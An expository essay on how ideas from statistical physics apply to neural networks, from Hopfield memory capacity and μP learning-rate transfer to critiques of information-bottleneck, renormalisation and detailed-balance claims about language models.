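The network has N neurons. Neuron i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it is firing and −1 if it isn't. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but most later work uses ±1.) Every pair of neurons has a connection of strength Jᵢⱼ. At random moments, each neuron adds up its inputs,

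hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ

and takes the sign of the total as its new state. To store a set of patterns, one adds 1 to Jᵢⱼ for every pattern in which neurons i and j agree, and subtracts 1 for every pattern in which they differ. This is a version of a rule that Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, by which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection.

Hopfield gave each state of the network an energy:

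E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

The Ising model of magnetism has the same formula, with sᵢ as the direction of an atom's magnetic moment. The sum includes each pair of neurons twice, once with Jᵢⱼ and once with Jⱼᵢ. If the two are equal, the terms containing sᵢ add up to −sᵢhᵢ. An update sets sᵢ to the sign of hᵢ, which makes this total −|hᵢ|, its lowest possible value. An update that changes the neuron's state therefore lowers E by 2|hᵢ|. The network has a finite number of states, so E can't keep falling and the network must eventually stop changing.

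Suppose four neurons store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the network starts with the first neuron wrongly set to −1. The other three all push it towards +1, so its total input h₁ is 3, and flipping it to +1 lowers the energy from 0 to −6.

The proof requires symmetric connections. If neuron 1 copies neuron 2 while neuron 2 does the opposite of neuron 1, the pair never settles. Hopfield also simulated 30 neurons with random asymmetric connections. They usually settled anyway, though some runs ended in a short cycle or wandered among a few similar states.

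The energy argument holds for any symmetric connections, including random ones that store nothing, so it doesn't show that the network works as a memory. For that, the energy must also have low points at or near the stored patterns, a claim that could have failed. Hopfield tested it with five patterns in 30 neurons. About 85% of runs from random starting states ended in a stored pattern or its exact reverse, and about 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. When the network started with at most five neurons wrong, it reached the nearest memory over 90% of the time.

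### How many patterns fit?

When a network of N neurons stores K patterns, each pattern interferes with recall of the others. If the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern pushes every neuron towards the correct state with a strength of about N. The other K − 1 patterns add a random push, typically of size √(KN). Recall should therefore depend on the ratio K/N.

Hopfield made this calculation for neurons with states 1 and 0, for which the noise is relatively larger. With ten patterns in 100 neurons, each neuron had a calculated 0.9% chance of being wrong, so about 40% of the patterns should have had no errors. In the simulation, 60% had none. With 15 patterns, about half ended with fewer than five errors, and the rest became unrecognizable. Hopfield concluded that a network of N neurons could hold about 0.15N patterns.

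This calculation covers only the first update. A few wrong neurons change the inputs to all the others, which may produce more wrong neurons. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky dealt with this in 1985, using methods that physicists had just developed for spin glasses. A spin glass is a disordered magnet in which some pairs of atoms tend to line up and others tend to point in opposite directions. The methods average over all the random patterns and find states in which the errors are consistent with the noise they cause. With α for K/N, a very large network can recall a pattern only if some y satisfies

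√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) exp(−y²)

Here erf is the error function from statistics, and erf(y) is the overlap between the network's state and the pattern, which is 1 for perfect recall. The right-hand side is never more than 0.525, which it reaches when y is about 1.51. Recall is therefore impossible when α exceeds 0.525²/2, or 0.138. At that limit about 1.6% of the neurons are wrong, and just beyond it the memory collapses. The simpler noise calculation gives an error rate of 0.4% at the same load and predicts no collapse. Bialek (2024) points out in *Moving boundaries* that the collapse is a phase transition in the limit of infinite size.

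The match between 0.138 and Hopfield's 0.15 is partly luck. Hopfield's analysis shows that neurons with states of ±1 hold twice as many patterns at the same accuracy as the neurons he simulated. His simulated networks also had at most 100 neurons, too few for a sharp limit. Amit and colleagues ran a better test by simulating larger ±1 networks, and found a limit of 0.145 ± 0.01. The derivation of 0.138 has no parameters that could be adjusted to fit this result.

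The 0.138 limit applies to a model with random patterns, Hebb's rule and connections between pairs of neurons, not to neural networks in general. In that model's energy function, each pattern contributes the square of its match with the current state. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2016 that raising the match to a higher power n makes the number of patterns the network can store grow as Nⁿ⁻¹. Bialek notes that replacing the power with an exponential function makes the capacity grow exponentially with N.

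### What travelled from magnets to memory

Knuuttila and Loettgers (2014), in *Magnets, spins, and neurons*, use this history to study how models move between sciences. They argue that Hopfield borrowed a "model template", a set of equations together with a general idea of the kind of behaviour they describe. Here the idea was cooperative behaviour, in which many interacting parts produce something that none could produce alone.

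The comparison between neurons and interacting atoms needed details to be useful. B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley had made it in 1954, but only at a very general level. Hopfield first tried to build a memory from simple rules like those of the *Game of Life*, a computer simulation of growing and dying cells, and failed. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick's model of spin glasses, from the 1970s, supplied the energy with many low points that he needed. These low points are in random places in a spin glass, but Hebb's rule puts them where the memories should be, and the update rule takes the network to them.

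Physicists were still arguing about the mathematics of spin glasses when Hopfield borrowed the model. Knuuttila and Loettgers conclude that ease of calculation can't be the only reason models spread between fields. That seems right about Hopfield's borrowing, but physicists couldn't predict the storage limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron until they could do the calculation.

The model is a much weaker account of brains. Real neurons are not symmetrically connected, and in *Magnetized Memories* Knuuttila and Loettgers add that concepts such as temperature and phase transition don't correspond to anything measurable in the brain. They doubt that anyone could check the model's assumptions in the way Humphreys recommends. Those assumptions are easy to check in an artificial network, because the researcher chooses the patterns and sets the connections. The capacity formula is therefore a successful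 prediction about Hopfield networks, but it is little help in estimating how much a person can remember.

This makes the network what McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, calls a toy model, which can reveal the minimum that a phenomenon requires, rather than an effective theory, which represents a real system accurately. Theorists still built on it, extending Hopfield's idea from separate memories to continuous ones, such as the direction an animal is facing, which a ring of neurons could hold as a bump of activity. Bialek reports that neurons in one part of the fly brain seem to behave like such a ring and are physically arranged in one.

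### An error peak that physicists found early

Physicists applied similar methods to learning from examples. In many models, error on new data first falls as adjustable weights are added, then rises to a peak when there are just enough weights to fit the training examples perfectly, and then falls again. The second fall is unexpected because extra weights can let a model fit noise. Machine learning researchers widely noticed this "double descent" around 2019. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, point out that physicists had identified its essential structure in 1989, while studying phase transitions in perceptrons, which are simple early neural networks.

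Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n examples and d weights, the inputs are independent bell curves with the same variance, and the method picks the smallest weights that fit best. The noise in the data then adds an average error of

d/(n − d − 1) when d is below n − 1
n/(d − n − 1) when d is above n + 1

in units of the noise variance. With 100 examples, this is about 1 for 50 weights, 98 for 98 weights, 1 again for 200 weights and 0.11 for 1,000. Near the peak, the model can only just fit the noise, and it needs extreme weights to do so. With many more weights, it can spread the noise thinly.

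For models like this one, the theory gives the whole curve. Experiments show a similar peak in deep networks, but Huang and Deng say that there is no complete theory of the peak in those networks.

### How deep can a network be?

Methods from physics for averaging over randomness also suit an untrained network. Its weights come from a random number generator, so we know the assumption of randomness holds.

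Take a network with n units in each layer, weights with variance σ_w²/n, and biases (constants added to each unit's input) with variance σ_b². If n is large, the inputs to the units in a layer follow a bell curve with some variance q. From one layer to the next, the variance changes according to

q_next = σ_w² × average of φ(√q z)² + σ_b²

where φ is the activation function and z comes from a standard bell curve. Huang and Deng give the general version, which also follows how the network's responses to two different inputs are correlated.

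Now suppose the input changes very slightly. In each layer, the squared size of the resulting change is multiplied by

χ = σ_w² × average of φ′(√q z)²

If χ is less than 1, differences between inputs die out with depth, and the last layers represent different pictures in nearly the same way. Physicists call this the ordered phase. If χ is more than 1, the network is chaotic, and two nearly identical pictures end up with unrelated representations. Training signals travel backwards through the same layers, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

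For ReLU units, the slope φ′ is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half, so χ is σ_w²/2 and the boundary is at σ_w² = 2. Engineers had already reached that value by a simpler argument. If σ_w² is 1.8 instead, the squared signal shrinks by a tenth in each layer, and less than 0.003% of it is left after 100 layers.

Samuel Schoenholz, Justin Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a prediction about training in *Deep Information Propagation* (2017). On the ordered side, differences between inputs fade over a typical depth of

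ξ = −1/ln χ

layers, which is about 9.5 if χ is 0.9 and 99.5 if χ is 0.99. They argued that a network is trainable only if information can cross it. When they trained networks with various depths and weight variances, training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, or some 57 layers in the first case and 600 in the second. The factor of six came from the experiments. The theory supplied the way the limit changes with the weight variance, including its growth without bound near χ = 1. It also predicted that dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, would remove the boundary and cap the trainable depth, because it makes the network treat identical inputs differently.

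In 2018, Lechao Xiao and colleagues used this idea to train plain convolutional image networks of 10,000 layers, without the residual connections or normalisation that engineers had relied on for depth. Being at the boundary keeps the average squared signal constant, but random weights still stretch some directions and shrink others, and these differences multiply over thousands of layers. To prevent this, the team worked out how to draw random convolutional weights that preserve the length of every signal.

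However, the trained networks' accuracy on new images stopped improving with depth somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues inferred that residual connections probably help by defining a better class of models, as well as by making training possible. The theory had correctly identified what stops training from starting, but not what a network will learn.

According to Huang and Deng, research has since moved from networks at initialisation to how their internal representations change. In a very deep network with residual connections, signals remain stable if each layer's contribution is divided by the depth or by its square root. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reports that the two choices lead transformers to different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which matters more.

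### A learning rate that carries over

The most useful prediction in practice concerns a network's width. Choosing a good learning rate requires training a model many times, which is too expensive for the largest models. Engineers who design aircraft or pipes solve a similar problem by testing a small version and using a theory of what changes with size. Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is such a theory for neural networks.

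A unit with n inputs of about size 1 starts with weights that have random signs and a typical size of 1/√n. The products of the weights and inputs mostly cancel, so their sum is about 1 at any width. The effects of training updates add up instead, because each weight changes in a direction that depends on its input. The optimiser Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, so one step can change the sum by as much as nη. With η = 0.001, that is 0.26 for a width of 256 and 4.1 for a width of 4,096. The wider network therefore needs a learning rate 16 times smaller to get the same effect.

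Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked through all such scalings in 2021, writing each setting as a constant times a power of the width. They found that every scaling that neither blows up nor leaves the network stuck leads to one of two behaviours as the width grows. In one, the network's features stay fixed during training, as in the neural tangent kernel theory. In the other, they change. μP is the scaling under which all the layers change as much as they can without blowing up. For Adam, the settings vary with width as follows:

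| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the input | constant | constant |
| Between hidden layers | 1/width | 1/width |
| To the output | 1/width² | 1/width |

μP also divides attention scores by the number of entries in the key instead of its square root. If a query and a key each have 64 entries of ±1, their product is typically about 8 when the signs are random but can reach 64 when training has aligned them. This is an argument for a particular "temperature" in attention, and it doesn't involve free energy at all.

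With μP, the best values of the constants should be the same in small and large models. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this prediction in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). With the usual settings, the best learning rate for a transformer fell as the width grew, but with μP it hardly changed. They then tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its settings for one of 6.7 billion. The large model did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the final training run. Other differences from GPT-3 may have contributed to the better results, but they can't explain why the best learning rate hardly changed with width.

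The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, but not how quickly the best learning rate converges. If it converged slowly, small models would be useless for choosing the learning rate of larger ones. In practice, widths are also far smaller than the number of training examples. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, studies from 2024 and 2025 partly explain the success by showing that a few statistics of the network converge quickly under μP and roughly determine the best settings.

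### Equations that engineers build in

In other cases a formula from physics describes a network exactly because someone designed the network to obey it. David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski made Hopfield's updates random to produce the Boltzmann machine. A neuron that would lower the energy by switching is likely to switch, but it may also go the other way. They chose the probabilities so that in the long run the network's states follow the Gibbs distribution, so finding that distribution in a Boltzmann machine would be no discovery. The open question was whether such a network could learn. Some of its neurons represent data, while others are hidden. The learning rule compares how often two neurons are active together when the data are held in place and when the network runs freely, and changes their connection in proportion to the difference:

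change in Jᵢⱼ ∝ pᵢⱼ(data held) − pᵢⱼ(free)

The machine solved several small problems. A simplified version later helped convince researchers that they could train deep networks, though Bialek notes that today's networks learn by very different methods.

When neuroscientists apply a Gibbs distribution with the same form of energy to real neurons, they make an empirical claim. They can choose the model's connections to match how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together, then check whether the model predicts how often larger groups fire together. The prediction could easily fail, since nobody designed the neurons to follow the formula. Bialek reports that it works, sometimes in surprising quantitative detail.

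Diffusion models, which generate images, also have their physics built in. To prepare the training data, engineers add a little noise to a picture at each step:

x_next = √(1 − β) x + √β × noise

If β is 0.01, the original picture has 0.7% of its strength left after 1,000 steps, and the result is almost pure noise. In the limit of small steps, a theorem gives the exact reverse process, which turns noise into pictures. The reverse process requires the slope of the log-probability of noisy images, which engineers train a network to estimate.

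The theorem can't explain why the results look new. With a finite set of training pictures and a perfect estimate of the slope, the reverse process would only reproduce those pictures. New images come from the network's errors in estimating the slope. To predict them, researchers have to make assumptions about the network, for example that it uses only small patches of the image at a time. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites recent studies in which assumptions of this kind gave accurate quantitative predictions. Those predictions about trained networks could have been wrong, whereas the noising equation holds because researchers built it into the method.

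### The case for a "learning mechanics"

In that paper, which appeared in April 2026, Jamie Simon and colleagues argue that results like the neural tangent kernel and μP are the beginnings of a physics-like theory of training. They want this "learning mechanics" to start from the equations of training, make unambiguous quantitative statements, and have every major step confirmed by experiment. They also want it to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working. Training is well suited to such a theory because researchers know its equations exactly and can record every weight.

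The successes so far come close to that standard. Researchers derived the storage limit and the boundary between order and chaos without using the measurements that later confirmed them, and knew which assumptions they had made. It helped that they usually averaged over things that were random by construction, such as stored patterns or initial weights. Trained weights are not random in this way, which may be why the theories do less well after training has changed the network.

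Some of the other regularities that Simon and colleagues describe were first found in experiments. One concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. On a quadratic bowl with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so training diverges if λ is above 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks train on all their data at once, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. The textbook analysis that gives the threshold didn't predict this. Later work explained why the sharpness stops climbing by showing that the weights oscillate when it passes the threshold, and that these oscillations push them towards flatter regions. It is still unclear why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

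Scaling laws are a harder test. The loss of large models falls as a power of their size, data and computing, but no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues say that calculating the exponents in advance would be a decisive test of any explanation. Much of this work also rests on the belief that finite networks are approximations to infinite ones. They say this belief would be false if being finite turned out to bring some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

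They respond to the complaint that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that large networks worth studying are recent and that major sciences took decades too. They answer the objection that solvable models are far too simple to explain a language model by saying that a theory of one part can be useful without a theory of the whole. μP is a good example of this. They agree that a theory of data, which some critics call the real need, is necessary. This fits the trouble that singular learning theory has explaining performance on photographs or text. Their answer to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do is less convincing. They think it unlikely that AI working alone will suddenly solve the problem, but they give little evidence for this forecast. They add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can read, which would be true whether people or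 AI found it.

Huang and Deng place more emphasis on where each approximation holds. For example, the usual temperature for SGD is the learning rate divided by the batch size (the number of examples per step), which explains the rule of thumb that doubling both leaves training nearly unchanged. But the formula leaves out momentum and fails for large batches, where the noise no longer dominates.

They raise a similar problem with the Arrhenius equation, which Lakkapragada borrowed to predict delays in grokking. The equation assumes that noise has constant strength, and the time to escape from a low point grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. With squared error, the noise in SGD shrinks as the loss does. Takashi Mori and colleagues showed that the escape rate then depends on the difference in the logarithm of the loss. Under the Arrhenius equation, climbing from a loss of 0.1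 to 0.2 is as hard as climbing from 0.01 to 0.11. For SGD the second climb is much harder, because the loss has to grow elevenfold instead of doubling.

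## When does a physics-like pattern have another explanation?

Researchers could directly check the Arrhenius equation's assumption that noise is constant. A borrowed idea is harder to judge when its predicted pattern appears in the measurements, because a null model may produce the same pattern.

### Do networks learn by forgetting?

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that a good layer keeps whatever its input reveals about the right answer and discards the rest. They measured both with mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another:

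I(X;R) = H(X) − H(X|R)

Here X is the input, R is the layer's activations and H is entropy. If Y is the right answer, the ideal layer minimises

I(X;R) − β I(R;Y)

where β sets how much the answer matters. This trade-off is the "information bottleneck". Its solution has much the same form as a Gibbs distribution, with β in place of one over the temperature.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks approach this ideal in two phases. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. They used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and calculated the information by dividing that range into 30 equal bins and recording only which bin each activation fell into. Information about the answer rose for the first few hundred passes through the data, and then information about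 the input fell over thousands more.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used ideas from physics to explain this second phase, which they called compression. Once the error is small, the gradients are mostly noise, and the weights wander like diffusing particles. They argued that this wandering maximises entropy and so erases details of the input that don't affect the answer. They believed this was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

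However, an ordinary network adds no noise to its activations. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) explains that if the weights start at random and the activation function is invertible, every input almost certainly produces different activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the mutual information is then log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training. Any measured rise or fall therefore depends on how the activations are binned.

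*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) shows how binning can produce compression in a single hidden neuron. The neuron multiplies its input, drawn from a standard normal distribution, by a weight and applies tanh. The binned output carries 2.6 bits of information about the input at a weight of 0.1, 4.9 bits at 1, and 2.0 bits at 10. For still larger weights it approaches 1 bit, because almost every output lands in one of the two end bins. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network seems to gain information and then lose it, even though its exact output still differs for every input. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its large outputs don't crowd together.

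Saxe and colleagues tested each part of the original account. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the hidden layers no longer compressed, but the network still did well on new data. When they used all the training examples at every step, which removes the noise, tanh networks compressed much as before, so the noise wasn't causing the compression. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed even while they overfitted, so compression wasn't enough to prevent overfitting.

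In a task with 30 relevant and 70 irrelevant inputs, the network did eventually forget some information selectively, losing information about the irrelevant inputs. But this happened while it was still learning from the relevant inputs, and its total information about the input didn't fall.

According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the online review of the 2018 paper that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and offered a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no such phases.

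Lorenzen and colleagues settled part of the dispute by training networks whose activations could take only a limited number of values, which let them calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment, as one might expect when a classifier's outputs cluster near the right answers. The last hidden layer also compressed in tanh networks, but the earlier ones didn't, and no hidden layer compressed in ReLU networks. The original result therefore wasn't just an artefact of binning, but its critics were right that compression isn't general.

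Later results are similarly mixed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found compression in networks without saturating units, but only compression of the last layer correlated with better performance on new data. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's own thesis, acknowledges work in which compression depended on the initial weights, or appeared in ReLU networks only with weight decay. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) ran a test on handwritten digits and found no clear large-scale compression after the fitting phase.

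### Compression in language models

The two phases have since reappeared in much larger models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of language models with published copies from different stages of training. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the output rose first, then information about the input fell as the loss levelled off. Across 47 finished models from several families, the ratio of output information to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark scores.

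Whether the correlation shows forgetting again depends on how one measures information. Conklin and colleagues scale each token's activation vector to length one, compare its direction with 100 random directions, and use softmax to turn the comparisons into shares. This effectively sorts directions into soft-edged bins. Measured this way, information about the current token can fall without forgetting, because the model represents the same token more variously in different contexts. It also falls if the model represents different tokens more alike, which would be a kind of forgetting. Greater variation across contexts would fit their finding that better models hold proportionally less information about single tokens and more about the surrounding words.

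When Conklin and colleagues counted three or four tokens of context instead of one, information about the output fell along with information about the input. According to the theory, the second phase should preserve what matters for the output. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the two fall together because the input and output of a language model are pieces of the same text.

The exceptions are also a worry. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model drifted from the ideal late in training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to its small size. In the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model showed both phases but the 6.9-billion-parameter model didn't, which they attribute to too little training. Both explanations are plausible, but allowing either one after the fact makes the theory hard to contradict. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also gives a general reason to expect less compression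 in transformers, which is that residual connections tend to inhibit it.

Comparing trained weights with random ones can help separate what a model learns from what its design imposes. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, made this comparison in nine image networks by trying to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In seven of the networks, they could recover nearly all the variation in the first layer's input, but only 10% to 40% in the input to the last layer they compared. This decline depended strongly on how many input dimensions each layer had to compress into how many channels, although it resembles progressive forgetting. The difference between trained and random layers varied by architecture.

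### Is deep learning a kind of renormalisation?

Physicists discard detail on purpose when they use renormalisation. To study a magnet, they can replace each small block of atoms with a single "block spin", work out an energy function for the blocks, and repeat. In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab argued that stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines do the same thing. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a Boltzmann machine whose connections run only between visible units, v, and hidden units, h.

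The mapping uses a version of renormalisation due to Leo Kadanoff. If the original system has energy H(v), a function A(v,h) links it to the coarser description, whose energy H′(h) is given by

exp(−H′(h)) = Σ exp(A(v,h) − H(v)), summed over v

The Boltzmann machine has its own energy, E(v,h). Mehta and Schwab set A = H − E. The right-hand side then becomes the sum of exp(−E(v,h)), so H′ is exactly the energy the machine assigns to its hidden units.

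This works for any weights, including random ones, because A can absorb any difference between H and E. Training matters for a further condition, that summing exp(A) over all h gives one for every v. That condition holds only if the machine reproduces the distribution of the data. But it just makes exp(A) a set of probabilities for h given v, and any such set would satisfy Kadanoff's equation. Choosing the hidden units by tossing coins would meet the condition while keeping no information about the magnet.

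Mehta and Schwab also trained a stacked network, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on simulated pictures of a magnet. They gave the network no information about which atoms were neighbours, yet units in the higher layers responded to compact blocks of neighbouring atoms. However, neighbouring atoms are the most strongly correlated, so a network that only modelled correlations would probably group them too.

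Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick objected in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017) that renormalisation requires someone to say which features matter. To predict whether a liquid will burn a finger, a physicist can ignore almost everything about its molecules except the temperature. Lin and colleagues therefore compared renormalisation to learning with labelled answers, whereas Mehta and Schwab's machines learn without labels. An early version of the paper also claimed a counterexample to the mapping.

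Schwab and Mehta replied in a comment that the criticism misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure and that the counterexample was compatible with their mapping. They were right to defend the mapping, since no example could refute the substitution A = H − E. But because the substitution holds in every case, they can't use the mapping to answer the objection about features.

Coarse-graining a magnet moves it away from its critical temperature, so that a hot magnet looks hotter and a cold one colder. In *Scale-invariant feature extraction of neural network and renormalization group flow* (2018), Satoshi Iso, Shotaro Shiba and Sumito Yokoo trained a restricted Boltzmann machine on pictures of magnets at many temperatures, then passed pictures back and forth through it. The apparent temperature could have moved either way, and it moved towards the critical value, the opposite of what renormalisation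 does. The experiment doesn't directly test Mehta and Schwab's stack, because each pass returned a picture of the original size, but it shows that a machine covered by the mapping can behave quite unlike renormalisation.

### Zipf's law and critical points

At its critical temperature, a magnet contains aligned patches of every size. Some biophysicists have suggested that brains and other living systems are also near a critical point, and part of their evidence is Zipf's law. Under this law, the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. The law holds roughly for words in a text and for the firing patterns of some groups of neurons.

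Thierry Mora and William Bialek explained the connection in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2011). Suppose we give each pattern an energy of −ln p, where p is its probability. If p is proportional to one over the pattern's rank, then

ln(rank) = energy + constant

The rank is the number of patterns with at most that energy, so its logarithm is a kind of entropy. In physics, the slope of entropy against energy is one over the temperature, and the heat capacity becomes infinite where that slope stops changing, which is a sign of a critical point. Most systems are nowhere near a critical point, so it seemed that something, perhaps evolution, must have tuned the neurons.

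Schwab and Mehta, this time with Ilya Nemenman, supplied the null model in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (2014). They showed that a hidden variable that affects all the neurons at once can produce the law. Suppose that 100 neurons fire independently with the same probability, but that this probability changes with the brightness of the scene and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Averaged over brightness, a particular pattern with k neurons firing has probability

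1 / (101 × number of patterns with k neurons firing)

Rarer patterns therefore belong to larger groups, in roughly the proportion needed for Zipf's law, under which probability times rank is constant. A pattern with 40 neurons firing is about 26 million times less likely than one with 20, but probability times rank only doubles, from 0.026 to 0.052. If the firing probability is instead fixed at 0.2, the product falls from 0.13 to 0.000006. The neurons in this example don't interact, and nobody has tuned them. Schwab and colleagues proved that the law emerges in large systems under broad conditions, provided the hidden variable varies enough.

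Laurence Aitchison, Nicola Corradi and Peter Latham extended the argument in *Zipf's Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* (2016). For words, one such variable is the part of speech. Nouns, verbs and prepositions each have their own frequency distribution, and a mixture of them can follow Zipf's law even when the separate distributions don't. They also gave ways to check whether a hidden variable is responsible in a dataset, based on holding the variable fixed and seeing whether the law disappears. For neural data, this can mean comparing firing patterns only at the same moment after a stimulus.

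The thermodynamic description is correct whatever produced the patterns, because it follows from their probabilities. A shared input and direct interactions between neurons can lead to the same distribution of patterns, so counting patterns neither supports nor rules out interactions. The claim that something tuned the brain to a critical point needs separate evidence.

Similar caution applies to scaling laws. Huang and Deng note that the regularity of these laws invites comparison with systems near a critical point, but that researchers are still looking for the mechanism.

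### Do language models move downhill?

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports another equilibrium pattern in the output of language models. It studies agents that repeatedly feed a model's answer back to it as the next prompt. In the main task, the model sees a word such as WIZARDS, whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1, B as 2 and so on, and has to produce another word with the same total.

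In a system at thermal equilibrium, each change happens as often as its reverse. Physicists call this detailed balance:

π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g)

Here P(g|f) is the probability of moving from word f to word g, and π(f) is the share of the time that the process spends at f in the long run. When this holds, we can give each word a height, or "potential", V = −ln π, such that

ln[P(g|f) / P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g)

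A move to a lower word is then more likely than its reverse.

One can test for detailed balance without knowing the heights. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended, so the height differences around any closed loop add up to zero. For three words, this means that

P(g|f) P(h|g) P(f|h) = P(h|f) P(g|h) P(f|g)

Suppose a model goes from A to B, from B to C and from C to A 80% of the time, and in the reverse direction 20% of the time. The full loop is then 64 times as likely forwards as backwards, and no set of heights for A, B and C can account for that.

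Song and colleagues collected 20,000 generations from each of three models. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words. Its generations included 140 triplets with transitions in every direction, and the two sides of the equation agreed within the measurement error for these triplets. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only 13 valid words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 5.

In a second task, an agent that used several models proposed formulas to fit a set of data. Song and colleagues fitted a height to each formula, and the height differences had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured log ratios. They also searched for an explicit rule that calculates a formula's height from its features. The best rule they found gave a lower height after 69.56% of the frequent transitions, a higher one after 25.83%, and the same height after the rest.

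The heights were fitted to the same transitions they were tested against, so the correlation of 0.92 isn't a prediction. In a revised version, Song and colleagues added controls showing that detailed balance isn't automatic. When they sent each transition to a random destination and refitted the heights, the correlation was 0.00 for formulas and fell from 0.77 to 0.15 for GPT-5 Nano's words. For agents that worked with meaningless strings of digits, the correlations were only 0.37 and 0.43.

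The evidence is weaker than the number of generations suggests, though. Claude's valid words almost all led to ATTITUDE, and every pair of words with transitions both ways included it. There was therefore no two-way loop to test, and heights could be chosen to match any ratios. Even for GPT-5 Nano, a triplet counts only if all six transitions occurred. A strongly one-way cycle would seldom produce the reverse transitions, so the test would tend to miss it. Song and colleagues had 329 pairs of words with at least two transitions each way, and 8,805 pairs with transitions in one direction only. They report that the one-way pairs are broadly consistent with detailed balance, but most of those pairs have only one observed transition.

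### Potentials or popular words?

Suppose detailed balance does hold. Song and colleagues infer from this that models may generate text by implicitly learning potential functions rather than sets of rules and strategies. They describe the potential as reflecting, for example, how far the model perceives a state to be from the goal.

A null model that isn't in their paper suggests otherwise. Imagine a generator that prefers words that are popular and similar to the prompt:

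P(g|f) = s(f,g) q(g) / Z(f)

Here q(g) is the popularity of g, s(f,g) is a similarity that is the same in both directions, and Z(f) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this generator satisfies detailed balance, let π(f) be proportional to q(f)Z(f). Then Z(f) cancels, and

π(f) P(g|f) ∝ q(f) s(f,g) q(g)

Swapping f and g leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the two flows are exactly equal. Song and colleagues leave out cases where a model repeats its prompt, but setting s(f,f) to zero covers those cases.

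A generator that ignores its prompt is the special case in which s is always 1. It always picks g with probability q(g), and its potential is −ln q. Most of its frequent transitions would also go downhill. At most 20 words can have a probability of 5% or more, the threshold Song and colleagues use for "frequent", and moving to one of these from any other word means moving to a more probable word, which has a lower potential.

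The loop test can't show that a model has learned a potential instead of rules, because a generator that follows the rule "choose a common word that resembles the prompt" passes it perfectly. The test does exclude some rules, such as always choosing the next valid word in alphabetical order, which would produce a cycle.

A low potential also doesn't have to mean that a word is close to the goal. In the word task, every valid word meets the goal equally well. ATTITUDE may have the lowest potential just because of a well-known motivational slogan about its letters adding up to 100. In the formula task, Song and colleagues note that formulas with low potential don't necessarily fit the data better.

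More loop tests wouldn't separate the explanations, because any process that satisfies detailed balance has the form of the null model. Under detailed balance, the ratio P(g|f)/π(g) stays the same when f and g are swapped, so we can call the ratio similarity and π popularity. We can distinguish the two explanations only by measuring popularity and similarity independently.

One could measure popularity by asking the model many times for a valid word without showing it an example, and similarity by comparing spelling and meaning in a way that doesn't depend on the model's transitions. The null model then predicts every height, −ln[q(f)Z(f)], without any fitted parameters. Claude's results already rule out the simplest version, in which the prompt makes no difference, because TURKEY followed BUZZY about 36% of the time but never followed PERSONAL in 3,500 attempts.

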